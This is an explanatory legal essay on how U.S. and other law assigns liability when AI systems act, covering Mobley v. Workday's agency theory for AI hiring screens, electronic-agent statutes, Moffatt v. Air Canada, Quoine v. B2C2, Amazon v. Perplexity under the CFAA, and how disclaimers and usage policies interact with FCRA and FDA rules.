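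To belong to the group, a person must be at least 40 and have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and then either passed the result to the employer or rejected the person automatically. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, labels applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" label could count as a refusal to recommend, but left the parties to work out whether a "good" label would too.

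### The case in 2026

By 2026 three other applicants had joined Mobley as named plaintiffs, and they had added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday objected that a California law couldn't cover people who lived outside the state and applied for jobs outside it. On 22 June Lin rejected that argument. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the applicants had alleged that Workday designs, runs and controls its screening tools from its California headquarters. Lin reasoned that conduct inside the state isn't "extraterritorial" just because the person it harms lives elsewhere.

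Mobley's earlier California claim, that Workday aided its customers' discrimination, failed in 2024 because he hadn't identified any customer that discriminated. In 2026 the applicants sued Workday as an agent instead. In the June order, Lin also held, following a 2023 ruling by the California Supreme Court, that an agent is directly liable for what it does itself, so the applicants needn't first prove a case against an employer.

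Lin also kept a disability claim, in which one applicant alleges that hiring software can treat medical leave, or patterns that look like treatment and recovery, as signs of illness. She struck out two additions because she hadn't given permission for them: a claim about bias against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday is liable as an ordinary employer because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. After the ruling, Workday told Reuters that its recruiting tools don't make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

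*Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on another question, whether job applicants can sue for disparate impact under the age law. Workday says only employees can. HR Dive notes that the federal appeals courts based in Chicago and Atlanta have taken that view. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with them, the age claim will fail even if Workday is an agent, but the federal claims about race, sex and disability rest on other statutes.

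Bot Mutiny summarises the evidence behind Workday's November request to break up the age group and block the proposed classes. Workday says there is no sign that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people in the age group. It says the applicants' own expert didn't analyse age, because the data contains no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. It also says the applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

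The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. A test for bias would have to compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews, with the features on and off. The missing analysis of age is a bigger problem for the applicants, who must eventually prove a disparity. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Does the employer control the software?

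The usual summary of the common law of agency is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Under its test, as Chang describes it, the *principal* (here the employer) must indicate that it wants the agent to act for it, and the agent must agree or simply do the work. The agent must also act on the principal's behalf and be subject to the principal's control.

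Most elements of an agency relationship are easy to find in a contract for hiring software. The employer signs up and posts its vacancies, and the supplier screens applicants to fill the employer's jobs. The employer's control over the supplier is much harder to find. Suppose the supplier's model marks people down for a two-year gap in their work history. The employer can't see this because the supplier keeps the model secret, and couldn't order the supplier to stop even if it knew. A supplier could argue that it is an independent business selling a service, and that nobody directs the most important part of its work.

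Chang answers that the Restatement requires a right of control, whether or not the employer uses it. Under its comments, someone can also be an agent even if the principal can't direct their professional judgement. A lawyer, for example, is the client's agent even though the client doesn't supervise the legal reasoning. Employers can still switch off features of hiring software, change its settings, audit its results, overrule its ratings or end the contract, so on this view they have delegated only the moment-to-moment screening.

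Some of these powers are better evidence of agency than others. Anyone who buys a service can stop buying it, so the right to cancel shows very little. The Restatement puts more weight on the principal's right to give instructions during the work. An employer that can tell its supplier halfway through a hiring search to ignore gaps in employment has that right. An employer that can only switch a whole feature on or off has much less of it. Whether the supplier is an agent may therefore depend on the contract and on which settings the employer can change.

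Lin hasn't had to resolve this. In her July 2024 order, she didn't cite the Restatement, and she considered what function the employer handed over rather than who controls whom. She observed that nobody had alleged that customers had "tight control" of Workday's tools, and treated this as a reason to hold Workday liable separately. Under the Restatement, the same fact helps Workday. Chang can reply that agency needs far less control than employment does, and one federal appeals court has referred to a "minimal level of control". An appeals court that applied the Restatement strictly would still have to find at least that much control.

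### The guidance that the government withdrew

In May 2023 the EEOC published guidance on AI in hiring, under which a software supplier could be an employer's agent if the employer had given the supplier "significant authority" to act on its behalf. The EEOC relied on that guidance in its 2024 brief, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*. The EEOC took the guidance down on 27 January 2025, a week after President Trump returned to office. In April an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

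Chang thinks Mobley's theory survives the withdrawal because it rests on the common-law meaning of "agent" that *Darden* preserves. Lin's 2024 order supports this view because it relies on the statutes and earlier cases, not on the EEOC's reading. Chang adds that in 1998 the Supreme Court used the common law of agency to decide when an employer is liable for harassment by its supervisors.

Chang also thinks the EEOC's 2024 brief can still persuade a court, which seems optimistic now that the EEOC has deleted the guidance the brief cited. The withdrawal mostly makes the government less likely to bring such cases, and applicants can still bring their own.

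### Workday's objections and *Miller v. Maxwell's*

*Darden* helps to show who counts as an agent, but it doesn't settle whether Congress meant agents to be liable themselves. Workday argues that "any agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do, as companies normally are for their staff. The 1998 harassment cases fit that reading, because both concerned the employer's liability.

Workday's main authority is *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the federal age discrimination law. The court reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers to protect businesses with limited resources, so it could hardly have meant to make individual employees liable. The court also thought suing supervisors was unnecessary, because an employer that has to pay for a supervisor's discrimination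 will soon stop it.

Lin found that Workday had raised this argument too late, at the oral hearing, but answered it anyway. She reasoned that Workday isn't an individual with limited resources, and that its customers can't correct its behaviour as they could a supervisor's because they don't control its tools closely. She added that the plain words of the statutes make it unlawful for "any agent" of an employer to discriminate.

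Her answer is persuasive for a company with more than 11,500 customers, but less so for a two-person start-up that screens applicants for one large employer. The start-up would be an agent of an employer big enough for the law to cover, yet it resembles the small businesses that the judges in *Miller* wanted to protect. Since the Ninth Circuit has never ruled on outside companies, it could extend *Miller* to all of them, only small ones, or none.

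Workday also objected that if agents were liable, Congress would have had no reason to mention employment agencies separately. Lin replied that the two do different jobs and face different rules. An agency finds candidates and must not refuse to refer them for a discriminatory reason, while an agent can be the one that rejects them. In the same order, she held that Workday was not plausibly an agency but could be an agent.

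### Spreadsheets, ratings and rejections

Many software companies help with hiring without becoming an employer's agent. Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then rejects everyone over 40. The employer has broken the law, but the spreadsheet's maker took no part in choosing whom to hire, and neither did the email service that delivered the rejections. The table applies her reasoning to these and three other products.

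| Software | Who sets the standard | Is the supplier an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that sorts applicants by date of birth | The employer | No, according to Lin |
| Email service that delivers rejections | The employer | No, according to Lin |
| Form that turns away anyone without a licence the employer requires | The employer | Probably not, because it applies the employer's rule |
| Program that rates applicants for recruiters to consider | Mostly the supplier | Disputed |
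| Program that rejects applicants with low ratings by itself | Mostly the supplier | Yes, if Mobley proves what he alleges |

Whether a supplier is its customer's agent doesn't depend on whether its product uses AI. A supplier that devised a points formula with no AI and let it reject applicants would be doing much what Mobley accuses Workday of, while one whose language model only checked for a required licence would be closer to the maker of a spreadsheet.

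Ratings are the hard case. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the program labels 100 of them "strong". Recruiters are allowed to read all 1,000 applications but have time for only 100, and they interview 20 people. If all 20 come from the "strong" group, the program has in effect rejected the other 900 applicants, although nobody told it to reject anyone.

Chang would call the supplier an agent if recruiters almost never depart from the ratings, but not if they treat a rating as one consideration among several. Applicants could support such a claim with the supplier's advertising about how much reading its product saves, or with figures showing that nobody below a certain rating gets an interview. Agreement between recruiters and ratings is ambiguous evidence, as it was with bank clerks and credit scores, because careful recruiters would often agree with accurate ratings. Chang also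 cites *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), where the Supreme Court held that a manager's independent judgement doesn't necessarily break the link between a subordinate's bias and a dismissal. But that case was about what caused a decision, so it doesn't settle whether an outside supplier is an agent.

Lin has taken a broader view than Chang. In 2025 she wrote that taking part in a decision covers more than automatic rejection, and that the age claims could proceed together regardless of how much weight each employer gave the ratings. In July 2025 she added to the case two features that Workday had acquired with another company, HiredScore. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform.

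The difference affects whether thousands of people can sue together. On Chang's test, Workday might be the agent of an employer whose recruiters follow its ratings but not of one whose recruiters ignore them. Workday made a similar argument to Lin in November, saying that she could judge agency only job by job. Chang designed the test to show why Workday can be liable, but it could help the company avoid a class action.

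### California's definition

California's October 2025 regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act adopt the delegation test. Under them, an agent is anyone who performs "a function traditionally exercised by the employer" on the employer's behalf, even indirectly. This still applies if an automated decision system does the work wholly or partly. The definition doesn't mention control, so an applicant suing under it may not have to show that the employer could direct a model it couldn't inspect. The word "partly" should help people whom a program rated but did not reject, though they would still have to show that the supplier was performing the employer's function.

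Unlike the EEOC's guidance, these regulations are binding rules, and *Loper Bright* doesn't apply to them because it concerned federal agencies. The agreement between Lin's orders, the regulations and the applicants' latest complaint is weaker evidence that the theory is sound than Chang claims, because the three drafters weren't as independent as Chang's argument assumes. California finished its regulations more than a year after Lin's first order, and the applicants' lawyers wrote their latest complaint after both.

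Lin's June 2026 ruling, which applied the state Supreme Court's 2023 decision, extends the practical reach of California law. If she is right about location, a supplier that runs its screening from California may face the state's law over an applicant in Ohio. California's law would not help a Texan screened by a Texas supplier for a job in Dallas. Under federal law, that applicant's claim would depend on how judges read the undefined word "agent."

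## Who is legally acting when an AI agent acts for a user?

American law generally treats an AI agent's actions as those of a person or company, usually the one using it. The AI agent isn't anyone's legal agent, however closely its work resembles an assistant's. The general rule is enough to decide who made most of the purchases an AI agent completes, but it leaves open who pays when the agent makes a mistake and who "accesses" a website when the agent shops there.

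### Why software can't be a legal agent

In the common law, agency is a relationship between two persons. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a person is a human being, an organisation, a government or some other entity that can hold rights and owe duties. Workday, as a company, could therefore be its customers' agent, but a computer program cannot be anyone's agent. A comment in the Restatement describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and a person whose program malfunctions is in the same legal position as if other equipment had failed, even if nobody foresaw the fault.

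The rule makes practical sense because a legal agent owes duties such as loyalty and obedience to the principal, and must pay for losses caused by breaking them. Software has no money, so suing it would achieve nothing.

Treating an AI agent as a tool sometimes leaves its user worse off. If a human assistant buys something outside their instructions, the principal can refuse to pay unless the principal's own words or conduct led the seller to believe that the assistant had permission. It is harder to argue that a tool exceeded its authority. The rule can also help users. The law normally treats a principal as knowing what a human agent learns on the job, but a program can't "know" anything in the legal sense, so there may be no knowledge to attribute to its user.

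### The electronic-agent laws

Legislators dealt with contracts made by software long before language models could make purchases. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999. Nearly every state has enacted it, though New York has long used its own statute. Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000.

Both laws define an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without an individual's review. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent, and UETA's official comments call it a tool. An AI agent that books a hotel while its user sleeps easily fits the definition. If the agent only fills a basket and waits for the user to press "buy", the user makes the purchase and the definition hardly matters.

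Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent by doing something they are free to refuse, if they have reason to know that doing it will cause the agent to complete the deal. The narrower E-SIGN Act stops a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress didn't explain when an action is attributable. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which under its comments includes the acts of the person's electronic agent.

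A court therefore still has to decide whose electronic agent the program was. That was easy when a company ran its own ordering program. With an AI agent, the candidates include the user who gave the instruction, the company that runs the model and the business that built the shopping product. The user is the obvious choice when she asked for the purchase and her card was charged.

UETA's drafters expected artificial intelligence to raise this problem. In their comments, they assumed that an electronic agent works within its preset programming, but suggested that courts could interpret the definition to reflect programs that learn and act autonomously. They didn't say how the interpretation should change. A court might, for example, decline to attribute a purchase to a user if it was far outside what she could have expected.

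### Mistakes the user had no chance to correct

UETA lets individuals undo some mistakes. Suppose a woman wants one concert ticket but types 11, and the seller's site charges her without letting her check the order. She can cancel if she promptly tells the seller, takes reasonable steps to return the tickets, and hasn't used them or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms. But if the site showed her the order and asked her to confirm it, she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is less generous. The E-SIGN Act has no equivalent rule.

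The rule protects an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". If the user's AI agent mistakenly types 11 into the seller's site, no individual is dealing with the site. The user could argue that her agent's errors should count as hers, since its purchases do. That seems fair, but it would seldom help, because most online shops give customers a chance to correct errors on a confirmation page, and her agent would have clicked through it without her seeing it.

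### Air Canada's chatbot

Businesses are also responsible for the software they use to deal with customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on Air Canada's website that contradicted it, and the airline refused his claim.

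Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for what appeared on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another.

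The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't make businesses liable for every wrong answer a chatbot gives. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence.

### What did the software's owner know?

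One side's mistake usually doesn't undo a contract, but it can if the other side knew about the mistake and took advantage of it. That knowledge requirement is difficult to apply when two programs make the deal and nobody is watching.

Singapore's highest court considered the problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). In April 2017, a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off the market data it used to create orders. B2C2's trading program found too few orders to calculate a price, so it fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software, which was automatically closing some customers' positions, accepted that price. The next day Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

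Quoine argued that its customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 must have known. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, from when he wrote the relevant part of the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when market data ran out, and the court found that he wasn't trying to exploit anyone's mistake. It upheld the contracts and found that Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed the trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

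The majority's approach suits programs that do exactly what someone wrote, as these did, but it works poorly for a language model. Nobody at the developer chose a price or thought about the trade, and the user may have typed only "buy some ether if it looks cheap". A court could then learn almost nothing about the purchase from the programmer's state of mind. Mance's approach is easier to apply because it doesn't require a human decision about price before the trade.

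A language model may also leave a written record, which might include the sentence "this price is probably an error" just before it buys. On the tool view, the user doesn't know what the log contains until she reads it. A seller would reply that she shouldn't profit from a warning her own software produced. No American court appears to have decided the question.

### The wrong flight

Suppose a traveller in Chicago asks an AI agent to book a flight. She wants to fly to Portland, Oregon, which costs $310, but ends up with a non-refundable $180 ticket to Portland, Maine.

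In the first version, the error is in her instruction. She typed "the cheapest flight to Portland", and the agent found one. The airline received an ordinary booking in her name and had no reason to suspect a mistake, so she has to pay the $180. The UETA rule probably doesn't help her, because she made her mistake while instructing her own software, not while dealing with the airline's. A human assistant might have asked which Portland she meant, but it's hard to blame the developer for a booking that fits her request.

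In the second version, she typed "Portland, Oregon" and the model chose Maine anyway. A court would probably still hold her to the contract, because the airline couldn't see her instruction and the agent was her tool. Her complaint against the company that supplied the agent is stronger here. She could argue that the service didn't do what the company promised, or that the company was negligent. The company would respond that it told customers in its terms of use to check the agent's work, and that those terms limit its liability. She could also argue that the company, unlike its software, was her legal agent and owed her a duty of care, but she would have to show that she had enough control over the company.

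In the third version, the agent chose correctly from what it saw, but the airline's site had labelled the Maine flight "Portland, OR". The airline made this false statement through its own website, as Air Canada made one through its chatbot. The user has a strong claim to cancel the ticket and get her $180 back, and perhaps to recover any extra cost of reaching Oregon.

| Where the error lay | Does the ticket bind her? | Who probably bears the $180 loss |
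|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | Yes | She does |
| The model | Probably | She does at first, with a possible claim against the agent's supplier |
| The airline's website | Probably not, if she objects promptly | The airline |

These answers assume that she notices the mistake too late to cancel. Federal rules require airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours on bookings made at least a week before departure. If she reads the confirmation email that evening, she can usually cancel, no matter who made the mistake.

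The main dispute may be over what happened. The user needs records of her instruction and of the page the agent read, and both may be on the supplier's servers. The airline can show its page as it looked later, but perhaps not as it looked when the agent read it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The flight example assumes that the airline lets AI agents use its site. Amazon has tried to keep some agents off its site. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords. Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, a law against hacking, and a similar California law.

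To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out.

Amazon focused on authorisation. It had told Perplexity to stay out, and Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's traffic so that Amazon could block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon argued in its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is just as unlawful. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) also supported Amazon's position. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords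 with the third party, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

Perplexity replied that its users, not the company, had accessed Amazon's computers. In public it compared the assistant to hired help and accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor", Customer Experience Dive reported. The comparison doesn't fit Perplexity's legal argument very well, because an employee is a person who can enter a building on someone's behalf, whereas Perplexity needed the court to see the assistant as something its users operate.

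On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet out while the case continued. She found that a user's permission didn't count as Amazon's permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. The judges noted that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's site with Perplexity's help. They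 distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

The judges also applied the *rule of lenity*, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

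The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the result right both legally and technically. But it matters little that software isn't a person, as with OpenAI's similar argument against Nippon Life, because a company like Perplexity can access a computer by using a tool. The ruling depends on the route the data took. Suppose Perplexity moved the same assistant to its own servers and connected to Amazon from there. The user would make the same request and Amazon would receive the same order, yet Perplexity might now be the one accessing the site. The law firm Shumaker concludes that a system's architecture could be critical to liability. Developers may therefore choose a design for legal reasons that have little to do with safety or convenience.

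The judges also left open whether a user's permission is enough to authorise an AI agent, the question on which the trial judge had relied. They didn't have to decide it because they found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* remains a precedent against developers whose servers contact a site directly. The judges limited their holding to the two hacking laws and the evidence so far, and didn't rule out claims in contract or tort.

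Amazon asked for the ruling to be reconsidered, but the Ninth Circuit left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of misdescribing to the appeals judges how its servers work (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove this, it may be able to reopen the question of access. No later ruling appears to be public.

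Amazon now relies more on contract law. In September it also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

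That wording puts the breach on the customer. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue those users. A retailer has little reason to sue its own shoppers, but it could close their accounts. If a user wins the argument that she, not Perplexity, accessed the store, she has also accepted that she broke its rules.

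## What happens when one general-purpose model meets all these definitions?

The old definitions cover reports, refusals, products, advisers and agents, not AI models as such, so the law that applies to a general-purpose model's answer depends on what someone asks for and what they do with the reply. Suppose a developer offers one model as a chatbot and also lets other companies build products on it. A recruiter asks the model to rate a job applicant, and a loan officer asks whether to approve a loan. A man types in his symptoms, an investor asks for help rebalancing her portfolio, and a traveller tells the model to book a trip.

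| Request | Who acts | The element that decides | What a human reviewer changes | Who would owe the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate this applicant | The employer, or a company that sells it ratings | Whether a company supplies ratings to others for hiring (consumer report), or the employer has handed over its screening (agent) | Nothing for a consumer report, but a real review may keep the supplier from being an agent | The seller of the ratings and the employer, or the employer alone if it does the rating itself |
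| Approve or refuse this loan | The lender | In the US, the refusal; in the EU, how strongly the lender relies on a score | In the US, only the reasons the lender must give; in the EU, a real review may take the refusal outside Article 22 | The lender, and in the EU also a separate company that produced the score |
| Interpret these symptoms | The company that offers the product | The purpose the company objectively gives it | A health professional who can check the basis may take the software outside the definition of a device | The company that offers it for diagnosis |
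| Rebalance this portfolio | The company that sells the advice | Whether the advice is personal | The investor's own approval changes little | The company, if giving advice is part of its business |
| Book this trip | The traveller | Whether the booking counts as her act | If she confirms the order, the purchase is plainly hers | The traveller owes the fare, and the airline answers for errors on its site |

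State licensing law could also cover the man's question about his symptoms. That law depends mainly on what someone did for a patient, so the developer's purpose matters less.

### Facts that the developer may not see

Most of these cases depend on four kinds of fact about use: the purpose of an output, the personal detail that went into it, whether someone delegated a task, and how far someone relied on the result. For example, the text "3.5 out of 5" can be a consumer report if a company sells it to an employer, but no law in the table applies if the applicant asked for it to practise for an interview.

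*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why a developer may know so little about how its model is used. A company that builds software to screen tenants chooses that task before it trains anything. A general-purpose model has no such task, and another company can adapt it for one without knowing how the original developer built it or telling the developer what the task is. The features common to all the model's uses are mostly technical, such as its size, and they are poor indicators of the harm in any particular use.

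The developer can learn some of the four kinds of fact more easily than others. If it runs the model on its own servers, it could often detect a résumé or a list of shares in the requests, which would reveal the personal detail and sometimes the purpose. But it can't see whether the recruiter also read the applications with low ratings, or whether the bank refused everyone the model marked down. It is therefore least able to find out about delegation, which decides whether a supplier is an agent, and reliance, which decides whether a score is a decision under *SCHUFA*.

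### When the duty moves to the developer

The deployer usually owes the duty because it puts the model to a regulated use. A developer can also take on that role, most obviously through marketing. If it advertises the model to employers for ranking applicants, it can hardly claim that only its customers chose to use it for hiring.

A specialised product can have the same effect without such an advertisement. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for people who want help with test results, appointments and their uploaded health records. OpenAI said in its announcement that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Martin and Peile, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), reply that one diagnostic function is enough for the FDA to act, even if the other functions only encourage a healthy lifestyle. They also treat the lack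 of safeguards against self-diagnosis as a deliberate design choice.

That last argument is too broad, because it would make any chatbot that doesn't block questions about symptoms a medical device. The health records are better evidence, because OpenAI built this separate product, unlike its general assistant, around the information doctors use to diagnose people.

A developer's knowledge of how its model is used matters more under some laws than others. The FDA can count it as evidence of intended use. Under the FCRA, knowing that a customer uses the model to rate tenants may show that the developer expected that use, but *Zabriskie* also requires an intention to supply consumer reports. Knowledge matters least under the Advisers Act, because a company that regularly sells personal advice may be an adviser whether or not it planned to be.

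Under *Zabriskie*, a developer probably doesn't become a consumer reporting agency just by noticing that one customer sends 40,000 requests a month to score prospective tenants. But if the developer then tunes the model for tenant scoring and charges the customer for each score, its argument that it merely supplies a general tool becomes much weaker.

In its August discussion paper, the FDA considered letting a model's developer give the agency confidential information about the model, which medical device makers could refer to in their own applications, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The device maker would still be the applicant. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health-care provider groups want technology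 companies to be responsible for the safety of these devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is a strong argument against leaving the duty with doctors, but it doesn't settle which company should have it when a start-up builds a device on another company's model.

Contracts can shift the cost of a legal duty from one company to another. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates with its customers over who will reimburse whom for legal claims. A job applicant isn't a party to that contract and can still sue whichever company the law makes liable.

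### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run the model on their own computers. Chang argues that such a developer is not the agent of an employer who runs the model, because the two never agreed that the developer would act for the employer. If the employer's use of the model discriminates, the employer is liable.

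The publisher also seems to fall outside the FCRA, since it receives no information about applicants and sends no ratings to anyone. The employer doesn't take on all of the Act's duties either, because its in-house ratings of applicants usually aren't consumer reports. An applicant might therefore be able to see and dispute a rating produced on an outside hiring company's server, but not an identical rating produced on the employer's own machine. A refused borrower is better off because the lender must give specific reasons wherever the model runs.

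Publishing a model's weights doesn't always exempt the publisher from regulation. The definition of a medical device doesn't depend on who runs the software or whether anyone paid for it. A company that releases a model and describes it as a tool for detecting pneumonia on X-rays has given it a medical purpose. If the company releases a general model and a clinic adapts it for X-rays, the medical purpose is more naturally attributed to the clinic.

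### Two disclaimers, two results

Companies often try to settle these questions with a disclaimer. Filiquarian Publishing sold 99-cent mobile apps for searching criminal records in a particular state. It promoted one app to people who were "hiring somebody" and wanted to check for a record. In its terms, the company stated that the reports were not for employment screening and did not comply with the FCRA, and that anyone who used them for screening was solely responsible for following it.

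The FTC alleged that Filiquarian was a consumer reporting agency despite its disclaimers, because it advertised the reports for employment and expected that use. The Commission wrote in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2013) that the disclaimers "contradicted and failed to counteract" the advertising. The FTC's *Background screening reports and the FCRA* (2013), a post for businesses, explains that a company meeting the definition is a consumer reporting agency even if it denies being one.

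Filiquarian settled without admitting a violation, so no court tested the FTC's view. The FTC also charged Choice Level, which supplied the criminal records behind the apps. A claimant's comparison of Choice Level with the developer behind a hiring product would be weak, because Choice Level supplied the facts about each person and had the same owner as Filiquarian.

Warnings worked much better for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in a Georgia state court. A journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit. OpenAI's terms also warned of mistakes, and Riehl knew within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

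Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, the ABA Journal reported. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman argues that the case was too weak to reveal much about other claims. Riehl was also unusually well informed, and a reader who had never seen ChatGPT invent anything might have believed the answer.

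The two results are consistent because the laws depend on different facts. Defamation depends on what a reader would understand, and a warning can change that. FCRA coverage depended on what Filiquarian advertised and expected, and its fine print changed neither. A disclaimer is therefore most useful when it matches how a company behaves. Thomson Reuters, for example, avoided the FCRA partly because it took steps to stop subscribers from using its database for job checks.

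### What the usage policies require

AI companies now write parts of these old distinctions into their contracts. An earlier version of OpenAI's policy barred customers from using its services for the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without involving a licensed professional. The models kept answering legal and medical questions, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*.

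OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. They forbid "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that needs a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A company that sells a legal chatbot built on OpenAI's model can break this rule, but a woman who asks ChatGPT to draft her own court papers doesn't seem to. The old wording arguably covered her. The narrower rule puts the burden on deployers, but also makes it harder for OpenAI to call tailored answers to individuals misuse of its product.

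Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats four of the five requests in the table as "high-risk" recommendations. A qualified person with the authority to change the output must review it before anyone relies on it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. These requirements apply to ranking job applicants as well as rejecting them. They don't apply to explaining how investing works without applying it to someone's circumstances, or to using a fixed rule that leaves the model no judgement about the individual. These exceptions closely resemble the distinctions that courts drew in *Lowe* and *Mobley*.

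Anthropic's earlier notice, *Usage policy update*, limited the company's high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see. The current policy has no such limit, so it would cover a bank that uses Claude internally to score borrowers. It is less clear how the policy applies to the man with symptoms if he asks Claude directly, because no professional is involved.

These policies bind customers, but a court or regulator needn't accept a company's own account of what its product is for. The policies can still be evidence of purpose, especially if the company enforces them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they monitor for violations. But a developer that monitors its model also learns how people use it, so a company that found thousands of violations and did nothing could be worse off than one that didn't monitor at all.

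### How often models still warn people

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* reports that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Each model answered 500 medical questions three times. The study counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor didn't count. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

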